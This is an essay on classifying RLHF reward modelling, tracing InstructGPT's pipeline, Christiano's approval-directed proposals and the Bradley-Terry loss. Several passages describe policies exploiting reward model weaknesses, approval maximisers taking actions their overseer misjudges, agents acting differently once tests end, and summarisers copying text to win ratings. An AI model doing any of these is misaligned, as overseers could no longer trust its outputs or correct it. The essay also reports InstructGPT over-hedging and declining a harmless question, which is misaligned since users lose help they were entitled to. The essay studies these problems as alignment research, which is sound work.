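# Is RLHF reward modelling imitation, approval-direction or narrow value learning?

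## The three categories and the training pipeline they are applied to

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect the judgements, fit a second network to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build its InstructGPT model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe this sequence as the standard framework for aligning large language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

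In the mid-2010s the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, divided systems that serve a user's short-term wishes into imitation learners, approval-directed agents and narrow value learners. RLHF has something of each, so it is not obvious which category fits best. People write example answers for the model to copy. They also judge the model's own answers, and these judgements train a scoring function that looks a good deal like a record of what people value. The classification matters mainly because the categories suggest different ways for the system to go wrong.

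### The pipeline

The pipeline starts with pretraining, in which developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. The resulting model can continue a document, which is not the same as answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

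To close that gap, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. OpenAI then fine-tuned its pretrained model, GPT-3, by continuing its training on these demonstrations, a much smaller and more carefully written set of examples. This step is straightforward imitation learning.

Liu and colleagues describe limits of learning from demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a fixed set of them does not adapt when users' preferences change. For qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness, there is often no single correct answer to write down. People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one.

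So the next step is to collect comparisons from raters (the InstructGPT paper calls them "labelers", and later systems often use an AI instead of a person). OpenAI showed its raters four to nine answers to the same prompt and asked them to rank all the answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the whole set covered about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI instructed raters to work out what the prompt's writer had intended and to skip prompts where they could not tell. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

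OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and removed its final layer, which predicts the next token, so that the network returned a score instead. They trained it to score the preferred answer in each comparison above the other one. In a test with the raters split into five groups, reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% of the time for raters whose comparisons were not. The 69.6% figure is not far below the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

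The last step trains the language model itself, now called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing answers. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges the answers during this step, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used carried no human labels. A penalty grows as the policy departs from a reference model, in this case the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving its answers.

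Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Developers seldom run these steps only once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems in which developers repeatedly update the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than to a single algorithm. Lambert also notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that "RLHF" commonly refers to several overlapping methods, including some that train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

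### Christiano's three definitions

In Christiano's scheme, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, an approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

The three categories mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but they differ in which fact about the user determines the system's action. An imitative system takes the action the user would come up with. An approval-directed system takes the action the user would approve of, ideally after considering it at length. A narrow value learner takes the action that serves what the user is trying to get done, even if the user could not have proposed it or would not have rated it highly.

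Christiano called all three "act-based" because each is concerned with the user's short-term, instrumental preferences rather than a distant goal of the system's own. He thought this would help them tolerate errors. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that a user would not order, approve of or prefer their own death, so a system with a somewhat mistaken picture of its user would still ask before acting and refrain from manipulation. He also said they share a drawback, which is that the system has only as much foresight as its user. He thought the user could be slower than the system, as long as a person helped by other AI systems could work through in a few days a decision that the system makes in seconds.

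### One bug, three patches

One of Christiano's examples in the essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* is a person trying to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer leaves the discount-code field blank, and the shop's only programmer asks a coding system to fix it.

An imitation learner writes the patch she would have written, a two-line check at the top of the checkout function that skips the discount if the field is blank. The page stops crashing, but the blank value still reaches the code that prints receipts and causes a failure there, which she would have discovered a week later.

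An approval-directed agent looks for the patch that she would rate highest after reading it. One candidate changes the code that reads the form, so that a blank field becomes a discount of zero before it reaches any other function. She would not have thought of this, but when she reads the patch she sees that it removes the cause of the crash and fixes the receipts too, so she rates it above her own idea.

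Suppose that a script written by a former colleague uses the form-reading code to prepare the shop's monthly accounts, and counts every zero as a discount code redeemed. The highly rated patch would then silently corrupt the accounts. The programmer does not know this and could not learn it from the patch. A narrow value learner with access to the whole codebase, working from her aim (no crash, and nothing else broken), leaves the form-reading code alone and converts the blank to zero later, after the accounts script has taken its copy. On a quick reading, she might well find this patch fussier than the other and rate it lower.

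On most requests, the three systems would behave alike. If the bug were a misspelt variable name, for example, they would all make the same correction. They behave differently when there are gaps between what the user can produce, what she can recognise and what she wants. The size of those gaps depends on the time and information available. If the programmer had two days and an assistant that traced every use of the form-reading code, she would find the accounts script. She would then approve, on reflection, the same patch that the narrow value learner chose, and would probably dictate it as well. The gaps remain for a rater who has five minutes and sees only the patch. RLHF as OpenAI first ran it on language models was nearer to this second situation, since raters saw a prompt and some answers but not the setting in which anyone would use them.

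### Two meanings of narrow value learning

The third category is the troublesome one, because two writers have used its name differently.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano places narrow value learning at one end of a spectrum of systems that learn what a person wants. At the other end, an ambitious value learner learns preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing a person's goals after that person's death or, if humanity disappeared, to rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It may adopt subgoals quite unlike the person's own. In the example, it might conclude that the programmer should close the shop. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals and instrumental values that the person is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct only mistakes that the person could recognise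 as mistakes.

Christiano thought the ambitious version would be very hard because it needs answers in areas where people are unsure or contradict themselves, and he doubted that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah defines the idea more formally. The system learns an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, then maximises it. A utility function is a rule that assigns a value to any course of events. InstructGPT does not attempt this. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

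In his 2019 post *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defines narrow value learning as whatever produces the behaviour we want in some limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. Its simplest form is imitation, which limits the system to its supervisor's level. Learning from preferences over behaviour is another form, and can exceed that level because a supervisor can often judge a performance she could not give herself. Shah based the definition on observed behaviour so that it would include systems with no explicit representation of anyone's preferences. He also allowed for degrees of narrowness. A system that works out what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that behaved well on all possible inputs would be hard to distinguish from ambitious value learning.

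Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked Shah in a comment whether imitation and approval-directed agents were subsets of narrow value learning under Shah's definition but disjoint from it under Christiano's, and whether Shah had meant to overload the term. Shah agreed that they were subsets under his own definition. He was unsure about Christiano's, but would have included them there too, because a sufficiently good imitator or approval-directed agent would have to learn a person's instrumental goals to work at all. He said the overloading was intentional, since he took the definitions to be different ways of pointing at the same thing.

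Christiano's later remarks to Dai fit the disjoint reading better. He said that he mostly thought of narrow value learning as a substitute for imitation learning or approval-direction, so it is natural to count it as an alternative to them. He added that the concrete approval-directed agents he had written about were a different design. Realistically, he expected narrow value learning to be used as a distillation step and not as the whole AI. (Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the results of a slower and more careful process, such as a person working at length with AI assistants.) He thought that an agent trained by narrow value learning alone would probably fail to be both aligned and competitive with other systems.

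Christiano's definitions depend on what determines a system's choice. Shah is right that a good imitator needs to know a lot about what people want, but that concerns what the system represents. In the example, a system could know all about the accounts script and still submit the patch that the programmer would rate highest. Christiano's usage is therefore the useful one for classifying RLHF. Under Shah's, RLHF is narrow value learning almost by definition, because it learns from preferences over behaviour and produces wanted behaviour in the domain of its prompts, so the question would be settled without examining the reward model.

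Learning a reward function does not settle which category a method belongs to either. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from a person's demonstrations, seems to be a clear case of value learning. Yet Shah's post notes that its practitioners often present it as a technique for imitation, which uses the inferred reward to reproduce what the demonstrator did.

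### Preferences now and preferences on reflection

All of the definitions contain a "would", so much depends on when and under what conditions the user is supposed to be speaking. Christiano came to distinguish preferences as elicited, which are what people say when asked now, from preferences on reflection, which are what they would say after thinking for a long time with good information. One of his examples is the wish to stay in control of one's AI systems and be well informed about them. As an elicited preference, this wish gives little protection, because users who have lost control without noticing will report that all is well. He accepted that a particular process of reflection might lead a person to conclusions their present self would reject, and he left open whether any process captures what people "actually" want.

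This distinction is separate from the one between narrow and ambitious. The programmer's wish for a working checkout is narrow, but it still has an elicited version (the patch she rates highest this afternoon) and a reflective one (the patch she would choose if she knew about the accounts). Christiano's early writing did not separate the two distinctions, and he later acknowledged that he had used "narrow" where he now meant "short-term".

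RLHF collects elicited preferences, and it collects them from people other than the user. In Christiano's definitions, one person both makes the request and serves as the standard for the response. The InstructGPT pipeline has at least three parties. Customers wrote most of the prompts, contractors ranked the answers, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the ranking instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may misjudge what a user intended. They also found that InstructGPT hedged too much, even declining to predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, and suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. The ratings recorded a preference for hedged answers, but it is doubtful that many users shared it.

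### Four questions to put to the pipeline

A single label for all of RLHF is hard to defend without examining each part separately, and the definitions suggest what to ask about each one.

1. What are the data? A demonstration is evidence of what a person would do, and a comparison is evidence of what a person thinks of something already done. Neither is direct evidence of what the person is trying to achieve, though one can make inferences from both.
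2. What does the score estimate? It could be a forecast of a rater's verdict, or an estimate of how good the answer is, with the verdict as a noisy measurement. Ouyang and colleagues describe their reward model in the first way, as predicting which output raters would prefer. Liu and colleagues use the second description, in which comparisons give partial and noisy observations of an underlying utility. The training data can be identical in both cases.
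3. How far ahead does it look? Christiano's illustration was a chess player, who can have preferences about a move, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, and about leading a fulfilling life. He admitted that he did not know at which of these scales a system stays robust to mistakes. A score for one answer to one prompt would seem to belong near the move, but a rater may have consequences in mind when giving it.
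4. How hard does training optimise the score? Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's claim that act-based systems tolerate errors, accepted it for systems whose actions resemble a sample of what people do. He expected trouble once a system searches for the highest-scoring action, because the search can end up at extreme cases that nobody foresaw. By that argument the same reward model could be fairly safe under a strong penalty for leaving the reference model and unsafe under a weak one.

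## From approval-directed agents to reward models

Christiano defined the three categories and then helped to build RLHF, so the method's history may help to show which category it belongs to. RLHF was in large part a first step towards the approval-directed agent that Christiano had proposed but could not yet build. But several parts of the original design disappeared along the way, and RLHF also drew heavily on the work of researchers working on other problems.

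### Hugh and Arthur

In the essay *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When playing chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano accepts this as a real limitation. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so his performance is limited by the weaker of the two.

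Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical in the essay, since the scheme would be of little use if he had to rate every action himself. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after thinking for a very long time, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. These hypothetical ratings can cover much smaller decisions than anyone would bother to rate in practice, such as a chess program's choice of which line of play to examine next. Christiano thought that a system making billions of small decisions in this way could be much smarter than Hugh. One version of Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

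Hugh is supposed to give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences, so approval still involves a judgement about outcomes. In Christiano's example of how the ratings could go wrong, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur will drive across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to either rate crossing a bridge that collapses very low and penalise excessive caution only slightly, or mark down risky behaviour even when it turns out well.

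How Arthur would learn what Hugh approves of depends on the technology available. If a system could answer any question in ordinary language, a programmer could ask it what Hugh would say after a few hours. If the system understood only mathematics, the programmer would need a formal definition of approval. Christiano thought it would be harder still to use a system that could learn only from examples of rated actions. He considered this approach promising, but felt less comfortable with it and would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high. A reward model is such a system, since it relies only on a set of judgements and whatever it learned in pretraining.

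Arthur might also pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh's ratings well, which would defeat the purpose. Christiano proposed making the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. He thought this might give better results than simply maximising Hugh's approval. Hugh will sometimes rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it. An approval maximiser, which searches for the highest rating by any route, may find and take those actions. An agent whose internal steps also needed his approval would not look for his mistakes.

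Christiano doubted that every way of building AI would allow this. If developers search through possible agents as black boxes and keep the ones that behave well in tests, they don't control how those agents work inside. An agent that maximised Hugh's reported approval in the tests might do something else afterwards.

### A protocol with a challenger

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure that someone could program. The procedure uses two learning systems, called A and B.

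1. Whenever the system needs to act, A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system takes it and moves on.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores zero.
3. If B challenges, the system notifies a human operator. She scores A on whether the proposal was good and B on whether the challenge was appropriate, each as plus or minus one.
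4. The system then asks A for a new proposal, without having acted on the old one.

The operator can start any number of additional approval-directed agents to find and weigh faults in the proposal, a step Christiano considered critical. These assistants are more cautious than the main system because B can challenge every action they propose. Training uses only the cases that receive a score, so A learns to act as though a review were certain.

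Christiano's proposal depended on his hopes that AI systems would be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them, that an operator with enough help could evaluate a proposed action as if she were as smart as the systems assisting her, and that she could stop A from finding actions that were useless but immune to criticism. He had already withdrawn one safeguard, a less intelligent filter that checked the output of A and B before the operator saw it, because A and B might communicate implicitly with the filter. In that case, the filter's limited intelligence would guarantee nothing.

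This version is closer to RLHF because it uses reinforcement learning. Arthur was supposed to predict a rating and then choose, whereas A receives scores and adjusts. Christiano's first practical design lacked approval of internal steps, the feature that was supposed to stop an agent from exploiting its overseer's mistakes. He left this to future research. He pointed out that common training methods work backwards from the desired output, and so in a sense optimise only external behaviour, and he asked whether user feedback could adjust the internal processes instead.

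The protocol also does not separately estimate the operator's rating, since her scores go straight to the learners. RLHF reintroduces Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating as the reward model.

Christiano said that someone could already write code for the protocol, but he did not expect it to perform well in most domains. Making it work would probably mean "radically changing the formulation", perhaps until nothing of the original was left.

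### Three approaches to reward engineering

Christiano also described a more general form of the problem, which he called reward engineering, following the researcher Daniel Dewey. In this problem, developers train an agent by reinforcement learning and can consult an evaluator who is smarter than the agent. They need to use the evaluator's abilities to set rewards so that an agent that earns high rewards also behaves well. Christiano knew of three basic approaches.

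- Direct supervision, in which the evaluator judges the agent's behaviour and training maximises her judgement. Christiano added that in some contexts she could compare two behaviours instead of judging one in isolation.
- Imitation learning, in which the evaluator does the task herself and the agent learns to produce behaviour that looks similar.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, in which developers use the evaluator's own behaviour to infer what she is approximately maximising, then reward the agent for the same thing.

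The methods on Christiano's list correspond fairly well to approval-direction, imitation and narrow value learning, although they are ways of producing a training signal rather than descriptions of the finished agent. RLHF counts as direct supervision on this list, because its basic design is to compare two behaviours and train on the result.

Christiano saw problems with all of them. His example for direct supervision was an agent that was asked for an original picture and copied an existing one with some changes. The agent only has to look at one picture to make the copy, but the evaluator has to consider every existing picture to check for originality. Even an evaluator much smarter than the agent could miss the copying, because she lacks the agent's information about how it produced the picture. Christiano hoped that she could look at how the agent had worked, or that developers could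 train the agent to point out similarities to existing pictures. He noted that the second idea has a built-in conflict, since useful information will sometimes lower the agent's score.

For imitation, he imagined an evaluator who builds block towers quickly and drops only one in a hundred. A clumsier agent working at the same speed drops every tower. It ought to work slowly, but the evaluator never does, so it has no slow work to copy. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar gap. If the evaluator's towers are always perfect, her behaviour doesn't show whether she would sacrifice height or stability when she cannot have both. The developers could ask her, but they would then need a model of how her answers relate to her goals. Christiano considered direct supervision the more promising of the two, partly because a reward function learned from her behaviour would itself become a direct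 supervisor once the agent trained on it.

All of this assumed an evaluator smarter than the agent and unlimited evaluation. Christiano acknowledged that the evaluation might require too many resources, and that a working system would also need a way to learn from occasional rewards.

### Comparing clips of robots and video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported the first experiment in the line of work that led directly to InstructGPT. The researchers wanted to teach tasks for which a person could recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. An agent might need thousands of hours of practice, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the person's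 judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

The researchers ran three processes at the same time. The agent practised and adjusted its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. The system took pairs of short clips from this practice and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward network updated to fit all the choices so far. To make good use of the person's time, the researchers trained several reward networks and asked about the pairs for which the networks' predictions varied most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

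Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then compared pairs of clips that each lasted one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds over an average pair. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's own score, because raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car.

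The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour. In all, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some of the agents that played Pong learned not to lose points but never learned to score them, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward network had captured only part of what mattered, and it received no new comparisons once the agent's behaviour changed. The researchers concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

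### From clips to text

Christiano wanted to try the method on language straight away. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, also at OpenAI, built a prototype on an older type of language model, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018.

That team's first results appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model, and asked raters to pick the best of four outputs. For two tasks, the outputs were short continuations of a passage from a book, and raters were to prefer "positive and happy" continuations in one and "vividly descriptive" ones in the other. After training on about 5,000 choices per task, the model produced continuations that raters preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness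 and 86% for description.

The other tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 human judgements for each. The models trained on these tasks became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". The news model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and the Reddit model 71% of the time. Raters preferred the copied summaries to those written by people, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit. But they liked the summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences of the text even more.

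Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying. A sentence lifted from an article is usually true, and a rater who mostly checks for copying can work quickly. The researchers concluded that the quality they wanted the model to learn did not match what the raters had evaluated. The model learned the raters' somewhat different standard, which seems to be good evidence that the method targets what raters evaluate when this differs from what researchers intend.

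In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap by managing the raters more closely. They sent out comparisons in large batches, gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The researchers said that their own judgement of quality was the real standard, and that they hired raters because they had limited time to make the comparisons themselves.

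This time raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and reported that the training data took thousands of hours of raters' time, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, 43% of the time. The reward model scored each summary only once it was complete.

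InstructGPT extended the method to almost anything a customer might ask for, with rankings on about 33,000 prompts. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. They prioritised helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but in the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about.

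### What changed between the proposal and the practice

By 2022, a good deal had changed since Hugh and Arthur.

| Feature | Approval-directed proposals | RLHF on language models, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What an overseer would say after hours of thought, or much longer | What a paid rater chooses after reading the outputs once or twice |
| Thing judged | A single action, perhaps a single step of reasoning | A whole continuation, summary or answer |
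| Form of the judgement | A score | A choice between outputs, or a ranking of them |
| Help for the judge | Any number of AI assistants | Mostly written instructions, worked examples and a chat room |
| Search for faults | A second learner challenges suspicious actions | The rater looks for them |
| Internal steps | The overseer should approve of these too (an open problem in the concrete version) | No one judges them |
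| Use of the judgement | Arthur predicts it, or learner A trains on it directly | A reward model learns to predict it, and the policy trains on the prediction |

Some of these changes seem to have been made for practical reasons. Researchers switched from absolute scores to comparisons because people find it hard to score consistently, as Christiano and colleagues found with their clips. The idea of approval doesn't require a numerical score. Researchers also postponed AI assistance for raters rather than rejecting it. Stiennon and colleagues named it as future work for tasks in which people cannot easily judge the output.

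The loss of deliberation matters more for the classification. RLHF keeps the hypothetical rating, since during the last stage of training the reward model predicts how a person would judge each answer, though no person will ever judge it. But it predicts the judgement of someone working at ordinary speed, because those are the judgements in its training data. Arthur was meant to follow something close to preferences on reflection, whereas RLHF follows preferences as elicited. A developer could narrow this gap by giving raters more time and better tools, without changing the algorithm.

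Giving raters more time would not restore approval of internal steps, however, because RLHF adjusts the policy according to the score of the finished answer, with no information about how the policy arrived at it. Christiano had warned about this kind of training in his essays. In practice, RLHF kept the part of the proposal in which a system produces whatever gets a high rating, and left out the part that was supposed to make this safe. "Approval maximisation" therefore describes RLHF's design better than "approval-direction".

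### The other ancestry

Much of RLHF would probably exist even if Christiano had never written about approval. Christiano and colleagues describe a long line of earlier work on reinforcement learning from human ratings and rankings, and they cite none of his essays on approval-directed agents. They say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published in 2012 and extended in 2014. Those researchers also learned a reward from people's preferences, but in much simpler settings, and they asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour rather than short clips. Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as scaling human feedback to deep neural networks and far more complex behaviour.

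Other researchers had people supply rewards more directly. From 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a system that learns a model of a human trainer's feedback. In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used a trainer's feedback to teach a controller for a prosthetic limb, although their system learned only while the trainer was giving feedback. The technique for fitting a score to comparisons is older. Stiennon and colleagues trace their version to "learning to rank", a field whose methods order search results according to people's judgements or clicks. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the penalty for drifting from the reference model to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

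These precursors fall into different categories. The 2017 experiment collected its comparisons by closely following a method from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which assumed that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whatever comes closer to it. That is nearer to imitation, with comparisons in place of demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues also note that their work could be seen as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work together to maximise the person's reward function. In their version, the person can contribute only by stating preferences. On this description, RLHF is a form of value learning.

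The value-learning description became more prominent a year later. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made reward modelling the centre of a research programme at DeepMind. Three of them (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg) had worked on the clip experiments. The group aimed to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They proposed learning from the user's feedback a reward function that "captures their intentions", then training a policy to maximise it. They described this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

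Their example of success was Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. This is a long way from Arthur, who plays the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good. Leike and colleagues wanted the user to evaluate outcomes, so that a move which looked strange could still earn a high reward if it led to a win. (An approval-directed agent could also play Move 37, but only if its overseer, after enough thought and with enough help, would come to see the point of it.)

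The programme depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and the second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues supported the first by noting that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well when it has enough labelled data. This is a reasonable argument that a network could represent intentions, but it does not establish that ratings would lead the network to score answers by those intentions when ratings and intentions differ. The copied summaries of the following year were one such case. Leike and colleagues did not claim that success was guaranteed, and they set aside whose preferences should count by considering a single agent with a single user.

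They also planned to have agents trained by reward modelling help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent, and to repeat this with each new agent. Christiano had proposed something similar for the operator and her assistants. He described the target as approval and they described it as intentions, but both expected to need much the same methods.

Both descriptions carry over to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues cite the 2018 paper for their aim of making models act in accordance with users' intentions, but their main measure of success was how often raters preferred the model's answers.

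### What the history can settle

In 2023, Christiano described a view he had held since 2015. In the simplest plausible alignment strategies, he wrote, people, possibly with help from AI systems, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. Developers then train the model to produce actions that people rate highly. He contrasted this with trying to specify the human utility function formally.

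He had expected simple versions of the strategy to run into difficulties and perhaps fail. Evaluating consequences is hard, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification, in which a person works with the help of existing AI systems to train a better one. But before 2017 no one could yet build the remedies, and most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. He worked on RLHF to make later work on the remedies possible. He had hoped to build a first prototype of amplification with language models by around the end of 2018, a timeline he later called about two and a half times too optimistic.

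This account supports the view that Christiano saw RLHF as a basic version of his earlier proposals, with the assistance to be added later. It calls for some caution because he was defending his work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good, and he was one of many people who built the method. His summary also doesn't settle how to classify RLHF. Training a model to produce highly rated actions is direct supervision. But if people rate an action by how much they expect to like its consequences, their ratings also contain information about what they want, which a reward model could in principle learn.

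Christiano's categories depend on what determines a system's choice of action, not on where its designers got their ideas, so RLHF's history does not determine its category. If it did, RLHF would belong to all three. Someone who had never heard of approval-direction could have written the same program from the work on preferences and ranking, and it would have behaved the same way.

The history is useful for checking which of the old arguments still apply. Some of Christiano's reasons for thinking that an approval-directed agent would be safe relied on features that RLHF lacks. The clearest case is his argument that Arthur would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, which assumed that Hugh's approval also governed Arthur's internal steps. Calling InstructGPT approval-directed does not make that argument apply to it. The value-learning description has a similar weakness. Leike and colleagues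 assumed that reward models could learn users' intentions accurately enough, but whether a given reward model has done so depends on its data and training objective.

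## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is trained only to predict which of two answers a rater chose. If its score also measures what people value, that must come from an assumption about how raters choose or from something the network learned in pretraining.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score and converts any two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

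P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, σ, and the probability that A wins is usually written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the prediction at 73%, because the difference is still 1.

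To fit the scores, developers look for the ones that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. The loss, which Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, present as the first phase of RLHF, is the average over all comparisons of

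−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training on a comparison changes the scores, and surprising results change them more. A win for A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a win for B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. In general, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that A wins, which would be about 2.2 if 90 of the 100 raters chose A. If all of them did, a wider gap would always lower the loss, so only the limits of the network and the length of training would stop it from growing.

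The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which can differ greatly from how much better that answer is. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly every rater will choose the correctly spelled one, and the gap will be large. If two medical answers differ only in the dose they give, and raters don't notice that one dose is dangerous, they will split about evenly and the gap will be close to zero.

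### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Since only differences matter, the comparisons do not fix the overall level of the scores, which can be different for every prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) shows this with an example about whether to keep or replace an engine. Rawat starts with known rewards, calculates the policy that RLHF would produce from them, and then works backwards from the policy to the rewards. The recovered rewards are 0.76 too low for both actions at low mileage and 0.10 too high for both at high mileage, but the differences between keeping and replacing are exactly right. For the same reason, a score of 6 for a poem and 1 for tax advice would not show that raters thought the poem was better. This is mostly harmless in training, because the policy selects between answers to the same prompt.

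A more serious gap is that, as Rawat points out, comparisons identify differences in reward only where the data cover them. If raters never compared a verse answer with a prose one, many different reward functions would fit their choices equally well. The network will still score both answers, but the scores will depend on how it generalises.

The data also come from many people. Suppose that 60 raters prefer a short answer and 40 prefer a long one. The fitted gap is about 0.4 in favour of the short answer, the same as if every rater were unsure and chose the short answer 60% of the time. Pooling the comparisons produces a single score that depends on who gave the ratings and how the loss function combines them. Rawat argues that this does not recover a neutral "human preference".

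Sometimes the pooled score does not even predict the pooled choices. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, which can easily happen when people care about different things. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in each pair. Rawat also describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. Under that restriction, the standard Bradley-Terry fit can rank B above A even when everyone ranks A above B.

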